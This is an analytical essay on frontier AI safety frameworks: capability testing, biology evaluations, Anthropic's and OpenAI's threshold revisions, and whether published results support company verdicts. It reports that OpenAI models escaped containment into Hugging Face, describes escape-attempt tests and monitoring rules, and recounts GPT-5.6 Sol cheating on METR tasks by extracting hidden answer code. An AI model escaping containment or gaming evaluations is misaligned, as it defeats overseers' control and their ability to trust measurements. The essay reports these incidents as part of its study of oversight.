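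The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier project, with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which researchers fine-tuned very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. This may not carry over to biology, because a model can become more persuasive by packing more claims into its answers, while troubleshooting a cell culture requires knowing a lot about cells. Still, the result is a reason to test a fine-tuned model whenever the original was close to a threshold.

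The exemption is circular in the same way as the initial decision to test. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models and minor updates if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Ordinary product tests might reveal a general improvement, but they would be less likely to reveal one in virology.

Companies also have some discretion over which models they call "frontier". In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said that it wasn't a frontier model. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, and OpenAI published a detailed report on the more capable o3 in the same week. But Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

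### When a company pays for a deeper study

OpenAI relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models often. Advances in step-by-step reasoning let it improve a model without a major new training run, and no company could run a laboratory study for every update. OpenAI says it still conducts deep dives, but its framework doesn't specify how often.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decline to order further tests even when automated scores suggest that a model is approaching the Critical level. With Astra, however, OpenAI ran more evaluations between its August warning and its September verdict.

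Astra was an obvious candidate for further study because its early results were alarming. The greater risk is a dangerous model that scores low on the automated tests. Suppose the automated tests miss 20% of dangerous models, and a deep dive misses 10% of those it examines. If the company orders a deep dive only after a high automated score, it misses the first 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28% in total. It would have missed only 20% by acting on the automated tests alone.

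The deep dives in this example reduce false alarms, but they can't catch what the automated tests miss unless the company also studies some models that scored low. It could pick a few of these at random, as a tax office audits some returns that look normal.

The company also decides how hard testers try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says testers should, for example, fine-tune a model if it plans to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It wouldn't necessarily do this for a model that stays on its own servers, because customers normally can't retrain that model freely, but a thief who copied the weights could. So how thorough the tests should be depends partly on the company's security, which the company also judges.

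OpenAI has added tests since its containment failed and its models broke into Hugging Face. In one of these tests, OpenAI wrote in November 2026, teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from the sealed systems where it trains new ones. This is a good test of whether the containment works against a capable model.

### Written biology tests and the laboratory

Most automated biology tests consist of written questions, and models now do very well on them. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from spring 2025, beat human experts on three of six chemical and biological tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is skewed in the model's favor because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, scores like these make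 it very difficult to argue that the model knows too little to be useful.

A laboratory trial gave a different impression. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

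Both results can be right because they measure different things. A written test measures what the model knows when an expert has described the problem clearly. A novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and so may never ask the question the model could have answered. A novice who does notice still has to describe the problem, recognise which part of the answer matters, and carry it out by hand.

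The risk of failure also compounds over a long procedure, so a model that helps only modestly at each step can double the number of people who succeed. A novice with a 55% chance of completing each of five steps will finish the procedure about 5% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 63%, the novice will finish about 10% of the time.

The trial's reported percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. Even if language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size (153 people) would have failed to find a statistically significant difference roughly three times in four. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they didn't help.

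Each kind of test leaves out something important:

| | Written tests | The laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The model's knowledge and reasoning | What novices achieve with the model |
| What it leaves out | Manual skill, and whether a novice would ask the right questions | Experts, groups working together, and other stages such as formulating and releasing a weapon |
| Main weakness | Strong models all score near or above experts, so it stops separating them | So few people finish that even a large benefit is hard to detect |
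| Speed | A company can repeat it for every release | The results appeared in February 2026, for models from mid-2025 |

Other hands-on studies were rarer and weaker. According to Hong and colleagues, they typically had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. A company that wanted laboratory evidence about a new model would have to pay for a large trial and wait for the results, or extrapolate from how people performed with a much older model. Models released during 2026 are far more capable than the ones in this trial, so its results don't rule out danger from them.

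In biology, the cheap written tests that companies mostly rely on seem to make models look more dangerous than the laboratory trial does. This doesn't fit well with the critics' theory that companies would favor tests that make their models look safe. The written tests are weak proxies, but they probably err on the side of caution, at least for novices.

That caution helps only if the company acts on the high scores. Once models match experts on every written test, the company has to either add safeguards or find another reason to think a novice would fail, such as a trial like this one or the opinion of biologists it has hired.

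### What companies report about their biology tests

Readers can judge a company's choice of test only if the company describes the test properly. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in 2025, lists 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests of AI models. They include how many questions a test contains, how testers drew out the model's ability, how well humans did on it, and what result would rule a danger in or out.

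Reed and colleagues, who had helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Some criteria don't apply to every test, so the totals vary:

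| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Much of the missing information would have been easy to provide. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company gave some or all of what STREAM asks for, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For example, Google DeepMind gave the margins of error for a virology test but left out human experts' scores, while the other two companies did the opposite.

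No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may have security or commercial reasons for the first two omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish one question with the sensitive parts removed and let an independent body confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

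Third, and more seriously, Anthropic didn't make clear what combination of scores would have changed its conclusion, although it did publish thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than the company expected.

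These scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a company could score well with a useless test or badly with an excellent one. The sample was only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, so the companies weren't ignoring an agreed standard. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time. But they picked some of the best reports, so the average one was probably worse.

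The Virology Capabilities Test, in which models must find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, shows why the details of a test matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

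OpenAI disclosed which version of the test it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything. But the easier version had missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill, and the report included no warning that it might.

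## Whether thresholds change as models approach them

A company can run the same test on two models, get the same score, and still reach different verdicts because it rewrote the threshold in between. Critics suspect that companies loosen thresholds once a model gets close enough to make them burdensome to meet. Companies reply that they wrote the first thresholds before any model came near them, so they were bound to find mistakes later.

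Raising a capability threshold loosens the rule, because a model can become more dangerous before the company has to act. A company can also keep the threshold but require less once a model reaches it, for instance by accepting weaker safeguards or dropping a promise to stop.

### How learning would differ from loosening

Suppose a company changes its biological threshold from "significantly helps a weapons team" to "replaces the team's leading expert" two months before a release. It may have learned from biologists that ordinary help makes little difference, or it may have realised that its new model would cross the old threshold. The new wording would be the same either way, so outsiders need other clues:

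- whether the company made the change while its models were still far below the threshold;
- whether it also makes some rules stricter;
- whether it cites new evidence about the danger, and not just the cost or difficulty of complying;
- whether it publishes the verdict it would have reached under the old wording.

The timing of a threshold change is an imperfect clue to why the company made it. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections would happen mostly at that point too. The direction of a change can also mislead, since a company that deliberately set its first thresholds too low would mostly need to raise them.

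When accounting rules change, companies usually restate the previous year's figures so that investors can separate a real improvement from a new definition. An AI company that rewords a threshold could similarly judge its next model under both the old and new wording, which would make the verdict under the old wording harder to dismiss.

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic has the best-documented history because it records the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and usually gives reasons. These are the main ones from October 2024 to July 2026:

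| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Made the autonomous replication threshold a prompt for more testing | Looser |
| | Added a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
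| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional commitment to pause, and the lower AI research threshold | Looser |
| | Required regular Risk Reports | Stricter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined a doubling of AI progress more precisely | Clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed, probably looser |
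| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed what counts as crossing the AI research threshold | Clarified, in the looser direction |
| | Required Anthropic to disclose redactions in Risk Reports | Stricter |

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 after an internal review of how well it had followed the previous version. According to its public page of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the old policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin.

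Anthropic's explanations are reasonable. It said the shorter deadline encouraged rushed testing, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. But in both cases the company missed a requirement and then relaxed it. A three-day delay probably didn't affect anyone's safety, so this is better evidence of how Anthropic treats awkward rules than of danger.

The May 2025 change matters more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required the company's next security standard to stop "sophisticated insiders" from stealing a model's weights. These are people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had previously made this exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It put the standard into force for the first time later that month.

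Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's refusals, not from an employee stealing the weights. That is plausible, and the capability threshold didn't change. But the argument didn't depend on any new test result, and Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. Instead, Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, as critics would predict.

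### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from users or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a sufficiently advanced model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, such as a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic hasn't promised to stop, though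 in April it added a reminder that it was still free to.

This was a loosening. Anthropic justified it by arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused, not by claiming to have found that the models were less dangerous. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of what it expected competitors to do.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that one of Anthropic's models was approaching. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the lower AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without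 that threshold.

The practical loss was smaller than the timing suggests. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have needed to meet a security standard it already met and make a written case that the model wouldn't cause serious harm by pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work.

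In the new version, Anthropic removed an early-warning threshold for automated research. It also wrote that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder consequences.

The list of dangers got shorter too. Version 2.2 covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while the new weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic had also said it would investigate cyber operations to decide on a threshold in a future version, but version 3.0 has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyber risks were still missing from the core threats in August 2026. He understood the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

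### Two definitions that kept moving

Anthropic rewrote its highest threshold for AI research and its threshold for novel weapons more than once:

| Version | Automated AI research | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Progress over one year equals two years at the 2018–2024 average | A team with the skills of new biology PhDs could approximate a world-class state programme |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A model could "significantly help" people make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
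| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A model could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to make weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

In version 2.2, Anthropic measured AI research progress by effective computing power, which reflects both more computing and better methods. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in a single year would therefore be 35 × 35, or a little over 1,000-fold.

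To meet the speed test in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), progress must instead be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The fastest stretch of a period is always at least as fast as the average. If the fastest sustained rate had been 50-fold a year, doubling the pace would mean 2,500-fold growth in one year. The new test is probably harder to meet, though the comparison is rough because the versions measure progress slightly differently.

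Anthropic described the April change to this definition as a clarification. Some readers had thought a model would cross the threshold by doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said the threshold required the pace of AI progress itself to double. Anthropic chose this more demanding reading because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

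In July, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which a shortage of computing power would have halved the usual pace of AI progress, but automated research brought it back to normal. AI would then account for half of all progress, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration and a steady pace doesn't show that. The reasoning is coherent, but the rule also allows a company to become very dependent on automated research without crossing the threshold.

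This definition determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. It also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay if it has a lead, or if its competitors are better protected, apply. The longer a model takes to reach the threshold, the later these commitments apply.

Anthropic was fairly close to the threshold when it made these changes. Its August 2026 Risk Report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

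Anthropic's change to the novel weapons threshold was less one-sided, because it raised the required ability but lowered the required harm. It replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute", which requires much more ability. But the older wording required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and the newer wording includes weapons of comparable severity. Anthropic said the new version better matched the threat it was worried about.

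According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. The models might have crossed the February version, depending on whether the uplift extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the possible uplift, because outsiders would otherwise have had little reason to ask about it.

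Anthropic also had less to gain from this change than it would have a year earlier. In 2025, it expected a model at this level to need a new tier of security and safeguards against misuse. Under the 2026 versions, its own plan is mainly to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detection.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the earlier version would also have allowed the release of a dangerous model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or lower. The new version instead required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

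AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this standard "super vague" and pointed out that it could apply to any level of danger. OpenAI had replaced a fixed point on a scale with a judgement about what is sufficient, which could be stricter or looser than the old limit depending on how strict the committee is.

The same revision contained the much firmer promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical cyber threshold as "extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI said Astra had reached it:

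| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run after putting new safety requirements in place |
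| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations |

In September, OpenAI applied the same definition of the threshold that it had published in April 2025, even though a higher threshold would have spared it a lot of trouble. This is the best evidence against the claim that companies always redefine a threshold when a model reaches it.

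It is harder to assess whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI let some of the work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the two-week training pause, so the pause can't be attributed to the Critical threshold alone.

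OpenAI could argue that it never had to halt, because it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical in August, and by the time it did, it believed it had sufficient safeguards. The clause might be supposed to work this way, with the company preparing before it reaches a finding. But OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. If it had taken the same precaution with Astra and treated it as Critical, the duty to halt would have begun by 7 August.

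Even then, the halt might have been very short. Under the clause, OpenAI could end a halt by specifying safeguards that it judged good enough to meet a Critical standard. It listed several new controls on the same day as its warning. The announcement of 1 September describes Astra's protections in some detail, but it doesn't set a general standard for the next Critical model.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. In practice, the company became more careful than it had been in July.

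But it released a model that had reached the Critical threshold without publishing the update it had expected to make first, and its newer legal framework leaves out the promise to halt. So the threshold stayed in place when a model reached it, but halting, the strongest consequence of reaching it, became much less certain.

### Google DeepMind's extra warning level

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. The company also extended its safety reviews, which it had previously conducted before external launches, to large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced levels of AI research ability. The same update narrowed the definitions of its main thresholds to the most serious threats, which could make some of them looser.

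On 17 April 2026, DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it find and assess less extreme risks sooner. This is stricter than having only the main thresholds. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in 2025, when it removed its "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

A lower level gives a company time to prepare, but it constrains the company only if reaching it requires the company to act. In their short announcement, Flynn and colleagues describe the new levels as a way to spot and evaluate risks. They don't name any safeguards that would follow from reaching a level, or any model that was close to one. DeepMind's revisions therefore show that a company can make its framework stricter, but not what it would do under the pressure of a model nearing a level.

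### When a competitor's release weakens the rules

Marginal-risk clauses let a company's requirements change even if its own models and the evidence about them stay the same. The argument for them is that if a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, people who want to cause harm will use that one. Strict safeguards on a second model would then prevent little harm but would still hinder legitimate scientists.

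The conditions differ between companies. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already acted, but in 2025 Anthropic only had to judge that a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government for regulation, but unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay more protective than the competitor.

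The promise to stay more protective than a rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let 1% of dangerous requests through and a rival's let 10% through. OpenAI could let 9% through and keep the promise, although nine times as many dangerous requests would succeed on its model. The real protection is the further condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI judges that itself.

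Small increases can also add up. If five companies in turn each accept a 10% increase in the total risk because the others have already made the world more dangerous, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). After a second round, it is about 2.6 times the original level. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little to the risk that existed when it made its decision.

A company also can't easily inspect its rivals' safeguards, and it has a reason to judge them weak if that would let it relax its own. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply.

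In Anthropic's 2026 policy, this comparison, previously a footnote, becomes part of how the company can justify going ahead. If the company relies partly on marginal risk, it has to compare its models with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. These checks are useful, and the company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk.

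OpenAI said in its announcements about Astra that the safeguards were sufficient. It didn't use its clause about competitors to argue that a competitor had made them less important. Similar reasoning has had a greater effect so far on Anthropic, which gave up its unconditional commitments because of it.

### What ratings of the documents can show

A fixed scale could help outsiders judge whether a new version of a company's safety framework is weaker than the last one. The nonprofit SaferAI published such a scale in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

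The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Two of the most common weaknesses concerned thresholds. Companies generally hadn't quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. A company that combined the best existing practices would have scored only 52%.

Companies can fairly reply that these scores rate their documents, not their practices. OpenAI's monitoring improved substantially in August 2026 while its Preparedness Framework stayed the same, so a rating of that document wouldn't have changed. A company could also raise its score by making promises it later ignored. The ratings are most useful for measuring what a company has committed to, and scoring successive versions on the same criteria would show whether those commitments were shrinking. SaferAI's December study came too early to cover Anthropic's rewrite.

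### Whether companies learned or loosened

The timing fits the critics' account better than the companies'. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard. It also removed a research threshold two weeks after describing how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached it, and kept redefining the remaining research threshold as its own work accelerated. OpenAI replaced its "medium" limit as its models approached the High level in biology.

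Changes that made the policies stricter mostly added reporting, outside review, or thresholds that no model had yet reached, while changes that loosened them more often affected safeguards and promises to stop that would soon have become burdensome. The companies' reasons fit this pattern. They sometimes explained that a definition didn't match the danger, but Anthropic based its most important change on competition, not on evidence that its models were safer.

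Companies loosened the capability thresholds less than the requirements that apply once a model crosses them, so studying only the thresholds would miss most of the loosening. OpenAI applied its Critical cyber threshold as written, and some of Anthropic's threshold redefinitions would make sense even to someone with no stake in the result.

None of this proves that anyone changed a rule to pass a particular model. The record covers a few companies, and Anthropic looks worse partly because it explains its revisions in more detail than the others. But a company that wanted to show it was learning could easily also report how the same models fared under the old wording. The Next Web's account suggests that Anthropic explained the new weapons threshold in its August report and admitted significant uplift. Anthropic did not plainly state whether the same models crossed the threshold as worded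 in February.

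## Whether the verdicts follow from the results

A company can keep the same threshold for years and still reach a verdict that its published results don't support. Readers of a system card should be able to work out how the company got from its test scores to its conclusion, but in 2025 they mostly couldn't.

### What a 2025 review found

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the latest biology and cybersecurity test results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He compared each company's conclusion with its scores and looked for an explanation connecting the two, such as what a score means for a real attacker or what result would have led the company to a different conclusion. He found that the reports mostly didn't justify the companies' conclusions.

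The clearest case is probably OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it would no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which left o3 just below the High threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the scores suggested a dangerous ability, if anything. OpenAI didn't explain why it interpreted them differently.

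OpenAI's verdict may still have been right, even if the published evidence for it was poor. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gives the verdict some support, because novices with language models didn't complete more of the work than novices without them. But those results came out about ten months after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on them.

The other five cases had similar gaps:

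| Company and danger | Published results | Conclusion | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | Deep Research, a research agent, solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges | Not dangerous | The score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests | Not dangerous | A comparison with human experts |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Fairly low scores | Not dangerous | Its thresholds |
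| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4's scores, many with thresholds | Below the level of concern | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests mattered |
| Anthropic, cyber | Claude Opus 4 solved one easy and one of three medium network challenges, and did "generally higher" than an older model on three practice networks | Not dangerous | The actual results on the practice networks |

Only DeepMind's cyber scores seemed low enough to suggest the conclusion by themselves.

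Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker. That doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, since both models could be over the threshold. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, it wrote that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's Claude 4 report didn't mention this and said only that the new models were below the threshold on that test.

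Stein-Perlman relied on what the companies chose to publish, so he couldn't know what their staff had discussed. He argued that the companies were underestimating their models' capabilities through poor elicitation, but admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples because public information didn't allow a systematic study. All the models he covered are now old.

### How many attempts to count

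In one of those cherry-picked examples, Meta had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities in one of its models. When other researchers repeated its tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but the higher score invalidated Meta's argument for that conclusion.

Google DeepMind had only one test of AI research ability. It first gave its model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

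Extra attempts alone can produce a jump of this size. At a 15% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. DeepMind's score wasn't necessarily a plain success rate, so this is only a guide to what happened there. The effect of extra attempts depends on how good the model is:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
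|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the company sets its indicative threshold at 50%, the weakest model stays below it and the strongest stays above it, whichever column the company uses. The middle model crosses the threshold on the fifth attempt. For models like this one, which are the hardest to judge, the verdict depends on how many attempts the company counts.

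Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model might always solve the same 15% of tasks and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts per task would still give 15%. DeepMind's large increase suggests that its model could do much of the work, but not reliably.

Allowing several attempts makes most sense when someone can easily recognise a good result. A researcher who wants a faster program can ask for ten versions, time them all and keep the best. A novice growing a virus may need weeks to discover that an attempt has failed, so one or two attempts might be more realistic. Anthropic once gave another reason for allowing many attempts. It planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that people could easily improve a model that passes 10% of the time until it passes much more often. By the time of Stein-Perlman's review, Anthropic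 was giving its models one attempt at AI research tasks. A change like this can affect a verdict as much as rewording the threshold, but far fewer people will notice it.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Independent testers have to choose a counting rule too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

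METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
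| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a problem. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this strong. The choice would be different in a cybersecurity test, because breaking into the test's files is evidence of the ability the testers want to measure.

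METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. So METR's conclusion didn't follow from its main test either. But unlike OpenAI's report on o3, METR gave readers enough information to challenge its reasoning: it published all three numbers, explained why it trusted none of them and named the evidence it used instead.

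### Significant help with novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also found that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The two statements are consistent because Anthropic had recently reworded the threshold to require that a model substitute for scarce experts, not merely help people.

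Suppose a well-funded group has a 2% chance of building a new weapon by itself, a 6% chance with the model, and a 30% chance with a rare expert on its staff. The model triples the danger from this group but comes nowhere near replacing the expert. Anthropic could truthfully report both that the model provides significant uplift and that it is below the threshold. That verdict wouldn't establish that society should accept a tripling of the danger, because the threshold itself may be too high.

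Even so, substitution seems hard to test directly. Researchers would have to compare teams that have the model with teams that have the expert, and there are few such experts to recruit. The company therefore depends heavily on the opinion of the specialists it consults.

In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the lower of two thresholds, CB-1, but not the higher, CB-2. Reaching CB-1 means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

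In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't make a good enough case that a model was below a threshold. In September 2026 it was again unsure, but it concluded that the model was below CB-2 and kept the biological safeguards it already had. It may have been much more confident the second time. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong, which would justify very different decisions.

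### Whether AI research is already automated

Anthropic's verdicts on automated AI research are the hardest to check, because most of the evidence comes from inside the company. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model.

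METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse questions and poor framing. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to this kind of question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Survey size matters a lot when a company wants to show that nobody thinks a model can do something. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers believe that a model could replace a junior colleague. If the company asks ten researchers at random, there is an 11% chance that none of them believes this (0.8^10). With thirty researchers, the chance is about 0.1%.

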